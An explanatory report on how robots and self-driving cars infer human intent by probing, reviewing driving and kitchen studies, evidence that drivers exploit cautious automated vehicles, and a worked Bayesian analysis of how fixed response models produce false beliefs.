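# How people who adapt to or exploit a robot's probing mislead its inferences about their intent

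## How a robot reads intent from reactions to its probes

Robots that share space with people often need to know things no sensor can measure, such as where a person is heading, which dish a cook is making or whether a driver is paying attention. One way to find out is to act and watch the reaction. A self-driving car that needs to change lanes can edge towards the neighbouring lane. If the driver there slows down, that is some evidence that she has noticed the car and will make room. If she holds her speed, she may be looking at her phone or unwilling to let anyone in.

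What the car learns from a probe depends on its assumptions about how different drivers react. People who repeatedly meet a robot learn what it does, and some then respond differently, occasionally for their own benefit. A robot that keeps interpreting their reactions the same way can become confident in a false conclusion.

A *probe* is an action or question that the robot chooses partly because the person's reaction should reveal their *type*, a hidden fact about them such as a goal, a preference or a driving style. The *response model* is the probability the robot assumes for each human reaction, given the probe and the person's type. The robot's *belief* is the set of probabilities it currently gives to the possible types. In the lane example, the nudge is the probe, the types are "attentive" and "distracted", and under the response model, attentive drivers usually slow down when a car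 drifts towards them.

### From a reaction to a belief

Later work on probing still builds on a method from Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues' *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016). Most earlier systems passively watched a person, updated an estimate of the person's type and planned around it. In principle, a robot could weigh learning about the person against doing its job by treating the whole encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for acting when some facts are hidden. Solving that problem exactly takes too much computation, so Sadigh and colleagues concentrated on deliberately gathering information, which passive systems did not do.

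After each reaction the car revises its belief by Bayes' rule. With θ for the type, b for the old belief and b′ for the new one, the update is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(reaction | state, probe, θ)

where the state covers the positions, headings and speeds of the cars. Suppose the car starts with even odds between attentive and distracted. Suppose also that the response model gives an attentive driver a 90 per cent chance of slowing when the car nudges in, and a distracted driver a 20 per cent chance. The driver slows. The car multiplies 0.5 by 0.9 for one type and 0.5 by 0.2 for the other, rescales the two results so that they sum to one, and arrives at a probability of about 0.82 that she is attentive. If she had kept her speed, the same arithmetic would have given about 0.11.

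The numbers 90 and 20 have to come from somewhere. Sadigh and colleagues treat a driver as someone with a reward function, a score that combines speed, lane-keeping and distance from other cars, with weights that depend on her type. Reactions that earn her less reward are exponentially less likely. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, use the same update and write the rule out in full:

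P(reaction | state, probe, θ) = exp(R_θ(reaction)) / Σ exp(R_θ(r))

Here R_θ(reaction) is the reward that a person of type θ gets from the situation that the probe and her reaction produce, and the sum runs over every reaction r she could have. Researchers call a person who behaves this way *noisily rational*. She usually does roughly what is best for her, and she often makes small mistakes but rarely serious ones. Each extra unit of reward makes a reaction about 2.7 times as likely.

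To find the weights, Sadigh and colleagues recorded people driving in a simulator among cars on preset routes. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, to get weights for one generic driver. They created the two driver types by adjusting these weights themselves, so that the distracted driver put less weight on avoiding collisions. They based the "distracted" half of the response model on their own idea of how distraction looks from outside, rather than fitting it to distracted people.

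### Choosing what to try

A car that stays in its lane learns little, because both types of driver would probably carry on as before. A probe is useful when the types would react differently to it. Sadigh and colleagues measure the car's uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all types are equally likely and zero when one type is certain. For each candidate plan, the car predicts how each type would react, works out the belief that would follow, and averages the resulting entropy over its current belief. The expected fall in entropy is the *expected information gain*. With the illustrative numbers above, the nudge would lower the car's uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.6 bits on average.

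A car that cared only about information might do dangerous things to get it. The full objective therefore adds a task reward:

[H(b) − H(b′)] + λ · (task reward)

H stands for entropy, and λ sets the weight of the task reward relative to the information. The task reward leads the car to avoid collisions while it probes. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment and described the balance between probing and acting as an open problem. The car plans over a short horizon and recomputes its plan at every step.

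In a longer journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that the car inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go through, and sometimes reverses so that the other car goes first. Both behaviours came from the optimisation, without hand-coded signals.

### The driving study

Sadigh and colleagues tested three probes in which the car nudged into a driver's lane on a highway, braked in front of a driver following it, or crept into an intersection as a driver approached. In simulation, with drivers who followed the response model exactly, probing gave the car a more accurate belief about the driver's type than passive watching did in every scenario. Passive watching sometimes settled on the wrong type.

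They then put eight people aged 21 to 26 in a two-dimensional driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove under all four combinations of attentive or distracted driving and a probing or passive car. The researchers asked people to watch the road and avoid collisions during the attentive drives, and to play a game on a phone during the distracted ones. The car's estimated probability that the driver was attentive averaged .66 for attentive drivers and .34 for distracted ones.

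Those two averages pool the probing and passive cars, so they show that the car could tell the groups apart overall, but not how much the probing helped. Compared with the passive car, the probing car gave "attentive" a higher probability when the driver was attentive and a lower one when she was on her phone, and every difference was statistically significant. When the car crept into the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and stay out. The two groups' trajectories differed much less when the car just waited.

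This is decent evidence that real people's reactions can separate two types as different as these, but weak evidence about anything subtler. Eight young drivers took part. The researchers assigned each driver's type by instruction, so there was no reason for it to change during a drive, and the task gave drivers no reason to mislead the car. Because the study measured only the car's belief, it cannot show whether people reacted to the last nudge as they had to the first.

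### What the method holds fixed

Sadigh and colleagues state explicitly that a driver's type, meaning their driving style, stays the same throughout the interaction, while positions and speeds change as the cars move. The robot's update depends heavily on this because it multiplies the evidence from every reaction into a single belief, giving the earliest reaction as much weight as the latest.

The response function is also fixed. Engineers set the reward weights before the encounter, and a driver of a given type responds to the same nudge in the same state with the same probabilities the first time and the fiftieth. The model includes no memory of what the driver has learned about the car.

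The third fixed element is the car's assumption, when it plans, that the driver knows its coming actions in advance and picks whatever is best for her. Her reward in the model depends on speed, lanes and collisions, not on what the car will conclude from her behaviour. The model therefore leaves out drivers who brake to look cooperative or hold their speed to look distracted. Game theorists would call this a leader-follower game, with the car as leader. A review, *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), describes the follower in such models as a rational driver who plans in response to the car's plan and does not try to influence it.

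Sadigh and colleagues warned that the reward functions might be hard to obtain or inaccurate, and that a person's type could change over time. They also warned that the robot could cause this change, as when a defensive driver becomes more aggressive because the car probes her. They had not tested whether people would accept being probed.

Work over the following decade has mostly kept these assumptions. In their 2023 simulations, Wang and colleagues gave every human-driven car constant driving parameters. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, extended probing to groups, with a robot that moves through a crowd to infer each person's personality. They assume that personality is the only hidden influence on how people walk and that it does not change. Citing the 2016 paper, they also assume that people will not act to influence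 the robot. Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, let a driver's intent take several forms, so that yielding might mean gradual slowing or sudden braking. They set the parameters of each form offline and keep them fixed during inference, and their simulated drivers react predictably to the car's probes.

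*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, November 2026) relies more heavily on the assumption that a driver's characteristic stays fixed. Its planner keeps a wide safety margin while the car is unsure about the other driver and narrows it as the car becomes more certain. In simulated lane merges, the car succeeded in 94.6 per cent of runs and collided in 1.2 per cent, the best figures among the five planners compared. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much performance the car loses by not knowing the driver's true characteristic. The proof requires that the characteristic stay fixed and that the car's stated uncertainty match its real error on average. If a driver changes her behaviour partway through, both conditions can fail, and the margin may narrow around a wrong estimate. The paper leaves behaviour that varies over time to future work.

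It is reasonable to assume that a driver's style stays fixed during a merge, since a merge in those simulations takes about six seconds and few people change their style that quickly. The assumption is safest when the driver and the robot meet only once. A commuter who meets the same software every morning can keep a steady style within each merge and still respond to its nudges very differently than she did when the engineers fitted the model.

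### Goals in a kitchen and a game of hide-and-seek

Researchers have extended probing beyond driving, but they still model the person as fixed. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) starts from the observation that some situations reveal more about a person's goal than others. A cook who fetches a spoon could be making almost anything, but if she is holding kale in front of a pan and a salad bowl, her choice between them will show whether she is cooking the kale or making a salad.

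They call such a situation a *critical decision point*. For each possible goal, the robot has a policy bank, a collection of plausible ways to pursue that goal. The robot averages over the bank to get the probability of each next action under each goal, and uses these probabilities as its response model. It then adds up how much these predictions differ between every pair of goals. A state where the total exceeds a chosen threshold is a critical decision point. The planner looks a few moves ahead for robot actions that both help with the task and bring the person to such a point. The robot then observes what the person does and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of their goal.

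The disagreement between goals depends on the policy bank, the state and the history of the task, regardless of what the robot currently believes. Expected information gain does depend on those beliefs, so a robot that uses it may try to resolve whatever it happens to be unsure about.

In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. The robot favours actions that many recipes share, such as collecting water. As those run out, the person has to do something more specific. In simulation, the pair needed 0.70 more steps than the 18.7 that an average recipe requires. With the 2016 information-gain method, as Ghose and colleagues adapted it to the kitchen, the pair needed 7.02 extra steps, and with the other two comparison methods they needed 9.46 and 11.0. The simulated cook followed valid action sequences for the recipe, drawn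 from the same kind of task description that supplied the robot's training data, so the cook's behaviour fitted the response model about as well as any behaviour could.

The trials on a physical robot arm were two case studies with one of the researchers as the cook. For a kale and tomato smoothie, the robot settled on the right recipe by step 10 and wasted one step, while the other methods wasted seven to ten. For a nut and chocolate parfait, it wasted three steps because it fetched strawberries and blueberries for a similar recipe. These runs show that the system works on hardware, but they provide little evidence of how people unfamiliar with the method would behave.

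Hide-and-seek is the more interesting case because the person has a reason to hide her intentions. An autonomous seeker hunts a hider, and both are small wheeled robots with forward-facing cameras. The hider follows one of a few routes to a hiding place, and the seeker has to work out which. If the hider spots the seeker on the way, she makes a fixed evasive move, then returns to her route.

Ghose and colleagues compared their seeker, which used critical decision points, with one that wandered at random and one that only tried to close the distance. The distance-closing seeker kept coming into the hider's view and setting off the evasive move. Its estimate of her strategy then became inaccurate, because her movements were largely a reaction to the seeker and carried little information about where she had been going. The seeker that used critical decision points showed itself briefly, drove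 the hider towards a revealing spot, and then slipped out of view to watch her resume her route.

That observation is qualitative and comes from a simulation in which the hider's evasive move was scripted, so the hider learned nothing about the seeker. It still shows how a robot's behavior can spoil the evidence it is trying to collect. The remedy of having the seeker step out of view also depends on the script. It works if the hider forgets the seeker once it disappears, but a person who had played a few rounds might suspect that the seeker was still watching and take a false turn to mislead it.

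On real robots, over five trials for each of six strategies, the critical-decision-point seeker caught the hider in 27 ± 3 timesteps. The random seeker took 39 timesteps longer, and the distance-closing seeker took 24 longer. A researcher steered the hider with a game controller, following an assigned strategy from the bank. Ghose and colleagues assume that the strategy stays constant within a game and that people act rationally, make no mistakes and do not change task. So even in this competitive test, the hider followed a fixed strategy for evading capture and never tried to mislead the seeker about her route.

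In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, relax one of these assumptions. They note that most work on inferring goals treats intent as constant, and they built a cooking robot that looks for changes of goal. The robot keeps several candidate sets of the person's past actions. When none of them fits any policy in its bank, it infers that the person has switched dishes and starts to work out the new one. The person's type can now change, but the response model stays the same because the bank still defines what pursuing each goal looks like. If a cook kept to her recipe but started working around the robot's habits, the robot could wrongly infer that she had switched dishes.

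### Three ways people depart from the model

People can have quite different reasons for no longer behaving as a fixed response model predicts. This report uses *adaptation* to mean any change in a person's responses that comes from experience with the robot or knowledge of it, whatever the motive.

Much adaptation involves no strategy. A driver who has seen a car drift towards her lane and back a dozen times may stop braking for it because she has learned that she doesn't need to. Participants in the experiment behind *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) similarly revised their estimates of how likely an autonomous car was to stop as they encountered it repeatedly. The driver who no longer brakes is as attentive as before, but a car that hasn't updated its model of her responses will infer that she is distracted.

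*Exploitation* is adaptation that uses the robot's predictable behaviour for the person's own gain, to the detriment of the robot or its users. The car in the 2016 study could be exploited in this way. When drivers were distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply in front of them, or stopped at the intersection and even backed up to make space. This was sensible and safe, but it also means that an attentive driver who wants to go first only has to act distracted. There is evidence that some drivers do take advantage of cautious vehicles.

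A driver can also mislead the car while trying to help it. She may brake earlier and harder than she needs to, to make clear to the car that the gap is free. This is *pedagogical* behaviour, meaning that she acts to show an observer what she wants, whereas *literal* behaviour aims only at getting it. The noisily rational model covers only literal behaviour. A car that uses this model to interpret the exaggerated braking will look for a reward function that favours so much braking, and may mistake an ordinary courteous driver for an unusually timid one.

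A single reaction often has several possible explanations. A driver who holds her speed when the car nudges in may be on her phone, may have learned that the car always retreats, or may be counting on it to retreat. The fixed model includes a type only for the distracted driver.

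## What people learn about a cautious robot, and how they use it

Suppose a driver reaches a four-way stop just after an automated car. The car has priority, but she could go first anyway. If it yields, she saves a few seconds, a gain of b. If it keeps going, the two cars come into conflict, which costs her c and could mean anything from sharp braking to a crash. Counting waiting as zero, and writing p for the probability that the car yields, her average gain from going first is

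p · b − (1 − p) · c

This is above zero when

p > c / (b + c)

If her loss from a conflict is 19 times her gain from going first (b = 1, c = 19), the threshold is 0.95. She loses 1.0 on average by going first against a car that yields 90 per cent of the time, and gains 0.6 against one that yields 98 per cent of the time. Learning that a vehicle nearly always yields can therefore change what she does, even though she values her time and fears a crash as much as before.

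A driver could learn fairly quickly how often the car yields. If she starts by treating every value of p, the probability that it yields, as equally likely, then after seeing it yield n times in a row she should estimate p at (n + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate passes 0.95 at the 19th yield. If the car refuses once, she needs 38 yields to pass 0.95. Someone who has heard that these cars always stop may need no experience with them.

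The gain b and the cost c can also change. A driver who is late gains more by going first, and doubling b lowers the threshold to about 0.90. A car that brakes hard to avoid any collision lowers c, because a failed attempt then frightens the driver instead of causing a crash. If c falls from 19 to 4, the threshold drops to 0.80. Cautious software therefore makes going first more attractive both by yielding often and by making failed attempts less dangerous. Drivers differ in how hurried and how fearful they are, so probably a few will change their behaviour early and many won't change it at all.

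### Why people might treat a machine differently

Human drivers also give way much of the time, yet most people don't push in whenever they could get away with it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments to test whether people show the same restraint towards an AI system. Each of their American participants played short games for money with either an anonymous person or an AI agent.

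The game of Chicken is the closest to the four-way stop. Two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate, which here means giving way. If both give way, each gets 70 points. If only one gives way, she gets 20 and the other gets 100. If both push ahead, they get nothing. Pushing ahead therefore gains a player 30 points when the other gives way and loses her 20 when the other doesn't, so it is the better choice if p, the probability that the other gives way, is above 20/(30 + 20), or 0.4.

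When people played with other people, 69 per cent gave way. Pushing ahead would therefore have earned more on average, but most participants passed up the profit. When the partner was an AI agent, which cooperated at the same rate as the human players, only 56 per cent gave way. Participants expected much the same from both kinds of partner, with 67 per cent predicting that a human would cooperate and 70 per cent predicting that the AI agent would, but they were less willing to hold back with the AI agent.

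In the Trust game, the second player has no doubt about what her partner will do, because she chooses only after her partner has trusted her. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. When the partner was human, 75 per cent of second players chose the even split, compared with 34 per cent when the partner was an AI agent.

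Karpus and colleagues also checked whether people simply wanted to beat the machine. In the Stag Hunt game, a player can finish ahead of a cooperative partner only by giving up some of her own points. People cooperated about as often with AI agents (80 per cent) as with humans (86 per cent) in this game, and the difference was not statistically significant. They took advantage of the machine when they stood to gain from it. In another game, which tested how people repay a kindness, those who exploited an AI agent reported less guilt than those who exploited a person.

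Karpus and colleagues found the same Trust result when they repeated the experiment with different descriptions of the AI agent, including one in which its earnings went to an institution. The Chicken result was weaker. More people cooperated than before, which they attributed partly to less exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the pandemic.

These findings matter for a robot whose model of how people respond comes from watching them drive among other people. Such a model includes the restraint that drivers show each other, which some drivers may drop when they recognise a machine. The experiments involved no risk of a crash, and they cannot show how behaviour changes with experience because each participant played only one game.

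The effect also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) gave two of the games to 600 people in Japan and compared their choices with those of the earlier American participants. In the Trust game, 56 per cent of Japanese second players split the points evenly with an AI agent, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, Japanese participants cooperated with humans and AI agents almost equally often, at 41 and 42 per cent. Americans had cooperated with 49 per cent of humans and 36 per cent of AI agents.

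Karpus and colleagues conclude that people in Japan do not exploit AI agents more than they exploit humans, but their data support a smaller effect more firmly than no effect. Japanese second players in the Trust game still cooperated less with AI agents than with humans (56 against 66 per cent). That gap was not significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate difference. People in Japan who exploited an AI agent also felt much guiltier than those in the United States, rating their guilt at 2.5 rather than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. A response model fitted to drivers in one country may therefore be wrong in another, even for the same car.

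### What drivers did in simulators and on a test road

Games for points leave out most of what happens in traffic, where a driver has to judge speeds and distances in a second or two and may not notice what kind of car is coming. The clearest evidence that many drivers don't change how they drive around automated vehicles comes from *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), a simulator trial by TRL, a British transport research company. Sixty people read that automated vehicles avoid risks and obey traffic laws, then each completed ten drives lasting a minute or two. TRL gave the automated cars a visible roof sensor but programmed them to move exactly like the human-driven ones, so any difference in how people treated them had to come from what people believed.

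In one task, drivers had to cross a stream of 20 cars through gaps that grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. They showed no preference for pulling out in front of automated cars. Automated cars made up 16 to 20 per cent of the cars they pulled out in front of when a fifth of the traffic was automated, and 82 to 83 per cent when four-fifths was. Drivers also did not accept smaller gaps in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones. The average gap they accepted shrank from 4.62 to 4.42 seconds when automated cars made up most of the traffic, but this difference was small and only just reached statistical significance.

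The overtaking task gave slight evidence in the other direction. Drivers stuck behind a slow vehicle could pull out in front of an approaching car or wait for it to pass, and they waited in 315 of 360 drives. They pulled out in front of a human-driven car in 9 of 120 drives and an automated one in 36 of 240, which is twice the rate. TRL considered the numbers too small for a reliable test, and four of the 60 drivers accounted for nearly half of these manoeuvres. One of the four pulled out in front of every automated car and no human-driven one. He said the automated cars dropped back when he pulled out, although TRL had programmed both kinds to slow down.

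Most participants said afterwards that the type of vehicle had made no difference to them. A few had looked for automated cars because they felt they could use a smaller gap, and some said they would pull out in front of one if they were in a hurry. The remarks about hurry fit the threshold, since hurry raises b, and they also fit a German simulator experiment with 17 drivers, in which people under time pressure were more likely to accept a gap in front of an automated car.

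TRL's trial is good evidence that a short briefing does not change most people's driving, but much weaker evidence about the effect of experience. The trial was too short for participants to learn about the cars through repeated exposure, as TRL would have preferred. The participants also scored high on patience and care, and such drivers probably have a high threshold for changing how they drive.

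Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, studied the question on a real road. Eighteen men drove their own cars along a quiet three-kilometre stretch in the Netherlands, where they repeatedly met the same Toyota Prius. In some runs it looked like an ordinary car, and in others it had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side. The same professional driver drove it in a similar way throughout, but kept his hands low on the steering wheel when it was supposed to be driving itself.

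As the Prius approached, each participant waited to join the road and lowered his hand when he thought it was no longer safe to pull out. The time between the two cars at that moment is his critical gap. Critical gaps were significantly smaller when the Prius looked automated, although it drove no differently. Before the last three automated runs, about half the men read that the car avoided risks and predicted other drivers accurately, and the others read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. The average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds among the men who read the favorable description. It fell from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds among the others, which was not a significant change.

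The good news also affected overtaking. Men who had read it returned to their lane 1.3 seconds ahead of the Prius on average, compared with 1.7 seconds in automated runs without any information. They did not follow the automated car more closely or pass nearer to its side. Soni and colleagues point out that behaviour changed only in manoeuvres that put the participant in front of the car, where he depended on it to keep a safe distance. When he was behind it, his safety depended on his own driving. We would expect this pattern if drivers were responding to what they thought the car would do for them.

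This test provides only limited evidence. Participants risked nothing by lowering a hand, and nobody pulled out in front of the Prius. The men who read the good news started with larger gaps, so they had more room to reduce them, and the two groups did not differ significantly either before or after. Most participants had a technical background. Some said the warning hadn't worried them because they could see a driver in the car, so it might have an effect if the car were empty.

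The field test provides some evidence that drivers learned through repetition. Men who followed the Prius for a while before overtaking it left smaller gaps when they returned to their lane over successive encounters with the automated version. Those who overtook without slowing down first showed no such trend.

In another simulator experiment, drivers met oncoming automated and manual vehicles in a narrow passage. A member of the research team controlled both kinds and made them yield or insist on going first, sometimes clearly and sometimes ambiguously. Drivers expected very different things from the two kinds, but when the other vehicle moved clearly, they got through in about the same time with either. They also faced six ambiguous encounters, three with each kind. As these encounters were repeated, they got through faster with the automated vehicles but did not improve with the manual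 ones.

That result matters for probing because a small drift towards someone's lane is ambiguous. If people rely on what they know about a type of vehicle when its movements are unclear, their reactions to subtle probes may change sooner than their reactions to obvious manoeuvres. Quicker passing doesn't necessarily mean exploitation, though, because two drivers who understand each other both get through the gap sooner.

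### When drivers become more hesitant

Knowing that a car is automated can also make people hold back. Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, used a simulator experiment with 114 drivers that varied how defensive the automated cars were and whether people could tell them from ordinary ones. The more defensive cars kept 3.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front, and the less defensive ones 1.5 seconds. Participants first drove among these cars on a motorway and a regional road, then had to enter a main road from a stop sign, choosing among gaps of 3 to 10 seconds.

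Reddy and colleagues used these choices to estimate how drivers accept gaps, then put the estimates into a traffic simulation in which up to three-quarters of the vehicles were automated. Drivers on the side road waited longer as the share of automated vehicles rose. When the simulated drivers instead behaved as they would in all-human traffic, the simulation underestimated the delay by up to 75 per cent. Drivers who had adapted therefore rejected usable gaps in at least some conditions. Delays were among the largest when the automated cars were recognisable and less defensive.

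This shows that an engineer who expects adaptation to always make drivers bolder could correct a response model in the wrong direction. It does not directly test whether people exploit yielding, because the cars on the main road had priority and "defensive" referred to their following distance.

Drivers also react to automated cars that seem pushy. In a simulator case study, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some participants described the automated vehicles as aggressive or reckless, and every driver who noticed a difference between vehicles reported changing their behaviour. Some sped up to merge ahead, which a driver may do because she trusts the other car to stop or because she wants to get away from it, and the two motives look the same to an observer.

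*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews a dispute over why people change their behaviour around automated cars. Some researchers attribute the change to how the cars drive, while others argue that it depends on how much a person trusts the technology, whatever the car does. In the Dutch and British experiments, the "automated" vehicles drove like ordinary ones. The Dutch participants still changed their gaps, so believing that a car is automated can be enough to change behaviour. The review also cites evidence that aggressive drivers are more prone to exploit automated cars, which suggests that averages over a whole sample may hide a small group whose behaviour changes a great deal.

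### Robotaxis on public roads

The people in these experiments had little or no experience of real driverless cars. *It's just another car driving* (2025), a study of US residents who regularly encounter such cars, notes that earlier research had not collected data from people like them. Drivers in some cities now encounter robotaxis often, and the cars' sensors record what happens around them.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, analysed public recordings from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. They found 706 cases of a human driver moving into the lane just ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 of one moving in ahead of another human-driven vehicle nearby. The median gap between the entering car and the vehicle behind was 7.58 metres when that vehicle was a Waymo and 9.57 metres when a human was driving it. Among cases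 at similar speeds, the gap was still about 1.7 metres shorter for the Waymo.

This pattern could mean that drivers have learned that Waymos make room, but the rest of the data complicates that reading. Gaps under five metres, the most dangerous, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1 per cent of cases against 14.4). The Waymo also keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, so it may attract different cut-ins from those that human drivers face. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate this effect from deliberate exploitation.

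The speed of the entering cars is doubtful support for the claim that drivers exploit the Waymo. These cars were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than a human-driven vehicle. A car that enters a lane faster than the vehicle behind it is pulling away, which makes a short gap safer, so its driver has less need to rely on the other vehicle to brake.

The recordings last about nine seconds each and come from a dataset that Waymo released in 2021. They don't indicate whether a driver had met a Waymo before or recognised one. They therefore show a difference in how drivers treat automated and human-driven cars, but showing learning would require tracking changes in the same drivers over time. Earlier analyses of Waymo recordings also disagree. Reddy and colleagues cite one that found drivers left shorter time gaps behind automated cars than behind human-driven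 ones, and another, from the same data, that found they left longer gaps.

Crash reports are a poor guide to how people exploit a robot's caution. Waymo reported 78 serious crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counts 48 in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In six of these, the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. A driver exploiting the Waymo's caution would expect it to yield, but a driver who hits a yielding car from behind has failed to anticipate that.

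The most explicit account of exploitation comes from one driver's video, described in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*. She says she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when they arrived first, because she knows they will stop. Her explanation matches the threshold almost exactly, because she is confident about p and thinks the car's safety systems keep c low. One video cannot show how common this is, and she may have exaggerated for her audience. Similarly, a user told Deng et al. (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, that another vehicle may cut in while a robotaxi hesitates.

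Waymo says it is aiming for more assertive driving, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, so p may be changing. If it is, drivers who learned how the older software behaves would be relying on an outdated estimate.

### Exploiting a probe

All of this evidence concerns yielding. A driver who goes out of turn at a stop sign only needs to know that the other car will stop, and she doesn't hide what she is doing. But when a robot probes a driver, its next move depends on what it infers from her reaction, so she can exploit the probe by reacting in whatever way leads to the inference she prefers.

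In the lane-change example, if an attentive driver holds her speed and the car mistakes her for a distracted one and returns to its own lane, she keeps her place. The same threshold applies, but p is now the chance that the car retreats when she holds her speed. She can learn to do this without knowing Bayes' rule or even realising that the nudge is a test, by noticing after a few mornings that the car retreats when she ignores it.

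*Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment to this situation. Nineteen people in a driving simulator made 3,800 left turns across the path of an oncoming automated car that had the right of way. In some trials the car kept a constant speed. In others it braked for one second and then accelerated back to its original speed, or did the reverse. Each nudge shifted the car's position by about four metres and its arrival time by roughly a quarter of a second.

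The braking nudge raised the odds that a driver would turn in front of the car by about 65 per cent. The accelerating nudge, which took away as much time as the braking one gave, had no detectable effect. Drivers made use of a small movement in their favour and largely ignored one that should have discouraged them. Zgonnikov and colleagues did not set out to study exploitation, and drivers may simply find a slowing car easier to notice. The difference still gives reason to doubt that people react equally to a probe in either direction.

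The car in this experiment followed a script and wasn't trying to learn about the driver, so it had no beliefs that could be wrong. Each driver met every combination of nudge and starting speed 20 times in random order. The reported effects are averages over the whole session, so they don't show whether later nudges worked as well as the first. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), another simulator study, found that people accelerate differently depending on whether an automated car yields, refuses to yield or responds to them. A response model fitted to one style of robot driving may therefore not suit another.

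None of the studies described so far measures both how people adapt to a robot's probes and how wrong the robot's belief becomes as a result. Sadigh and colleagues tracked only the car's belief, and the studies of adaptation recorded changes in driving but involved no robot that was trying to infer anything. We can therefore only infer that people exploit probing, based on how they treat yielding and on a probing car's ability to reward them in the same way.

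An experiment could test this by having the same drivers meet a probing car many times, with a small payment for getting ahead of it, while an eye tracker measured whether they were attentive. The researchers would compare the car's estimate of each driver's attention with the eye tracker's record at each encounter, and do the same for a second group meeting the car for the first time. If the car became less accurate about the experienced drivers than about the newcomers in the same situations, adaptation would be the likely reason.

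## How a fixed response model turns learned behaviour into false beliefs

Nobody has run that experiment, but we can use Bayes' rule to work out what a probing car would conclude. The car might nudge towards the next lane to find out whether the driver there is "hurried" and wants to keep her place, or "flexible" and willing to make room. Sadigh and colleagues similarly expected that, among attentive drivers, aggressive ones would speed up when the car nudged in and timid ones would slow down.

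The numbers in this example are illustrative. The car starts with even odds that the driver is hurried or flexible. In its response model, a hurried driver accelerates with probability 0.8 when the car nudges, and a flexible driver does so with probability 0.2. Otherwise, the driver makes room.

Under this model, a hurried driver is four times as likely to accelerate as a flexible one, so each acceleration multiplies the odds on "hurried" by four. After three accelerations the odds are 64 to 1, and the car's belief that the driver is hurried has risen from 0.5 to 0.985. This inference is sound if drivers respond as the model assumes.

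Suppose that both types have encountered this software many times and have learned that it retreats when they accelerate. A flexible driver doesn't mind letting a car in, but she would rather not slow down, and she can now avoid it by accelerating slightly. Both types therefore accelerate with probability 0.9. An observer who knew this would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.9, or 1, after each acceleration, so its estimate would stay at 0.5 after three. The car still uses the old probabilities and reaches 0.985.

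The car will make this mistake often. About 73 per cent of both hurried and flexible drivers accelerate at all three nudges. The car assigns a 98.5 per cent probability that these drivers are hurried, but half of them are flexible. Another 24 per cent of each type accelerate at two of the three nudges, and the car assigns an 80 per cent probability that they are hurried.

If the car can't recognise individual drivers, it goes back to even odds at every encounter. But the driver remembers what she learned on earlier mornings, so the car can make the same mistake about her every day.

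### Why more evidence does not correct the belief

One might hope that a longer series of nudges would expose the error. To see why it doesn't, it helps to follow the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds on "hurried". They start at zero, and since multiplying odds means adding their logarithms, each acceleration adds ln 4 (about 1.39) and each time the driver makes room subtracts the same amount. For a flexible driver who accelerates nine times in ten, the average change per nudge is

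0.9 · ln 4 − 0.1 · ln 4 = 0.8 · ln 4 ≈ 1.11

The car's belief therefore drifts steadily towards the wrong type. It drifts faster than it would have moved towards the right type before the same driver learned anything about the car, when each nudge would have shifted the log-odds by 0.83. After ten nudges, if she accelerates in response to nine of them, the odds on "hurried" reach 65,536 to 1.

A car that recognises her and remembers earlier encounters has some protection, but not for long. If she makes room at eight of the first ten nudges, before she has learned that the car retreats, the odds on "flexible" reach 4,096 to 1. Once she has learned it, seven or eight more nudges bring the odds back to even, on average, and after about four more the car assigns a 98.5 per cent probability to her being hurried.

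The cause is *misspecification*, which means that no type in the response model fully matches how people respond. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) models a person's action as depending on her intention and on the last few steps of her history with the robot. A fixed response model leaves out that history, so it attributes the history's effects on her behaviour to her type.

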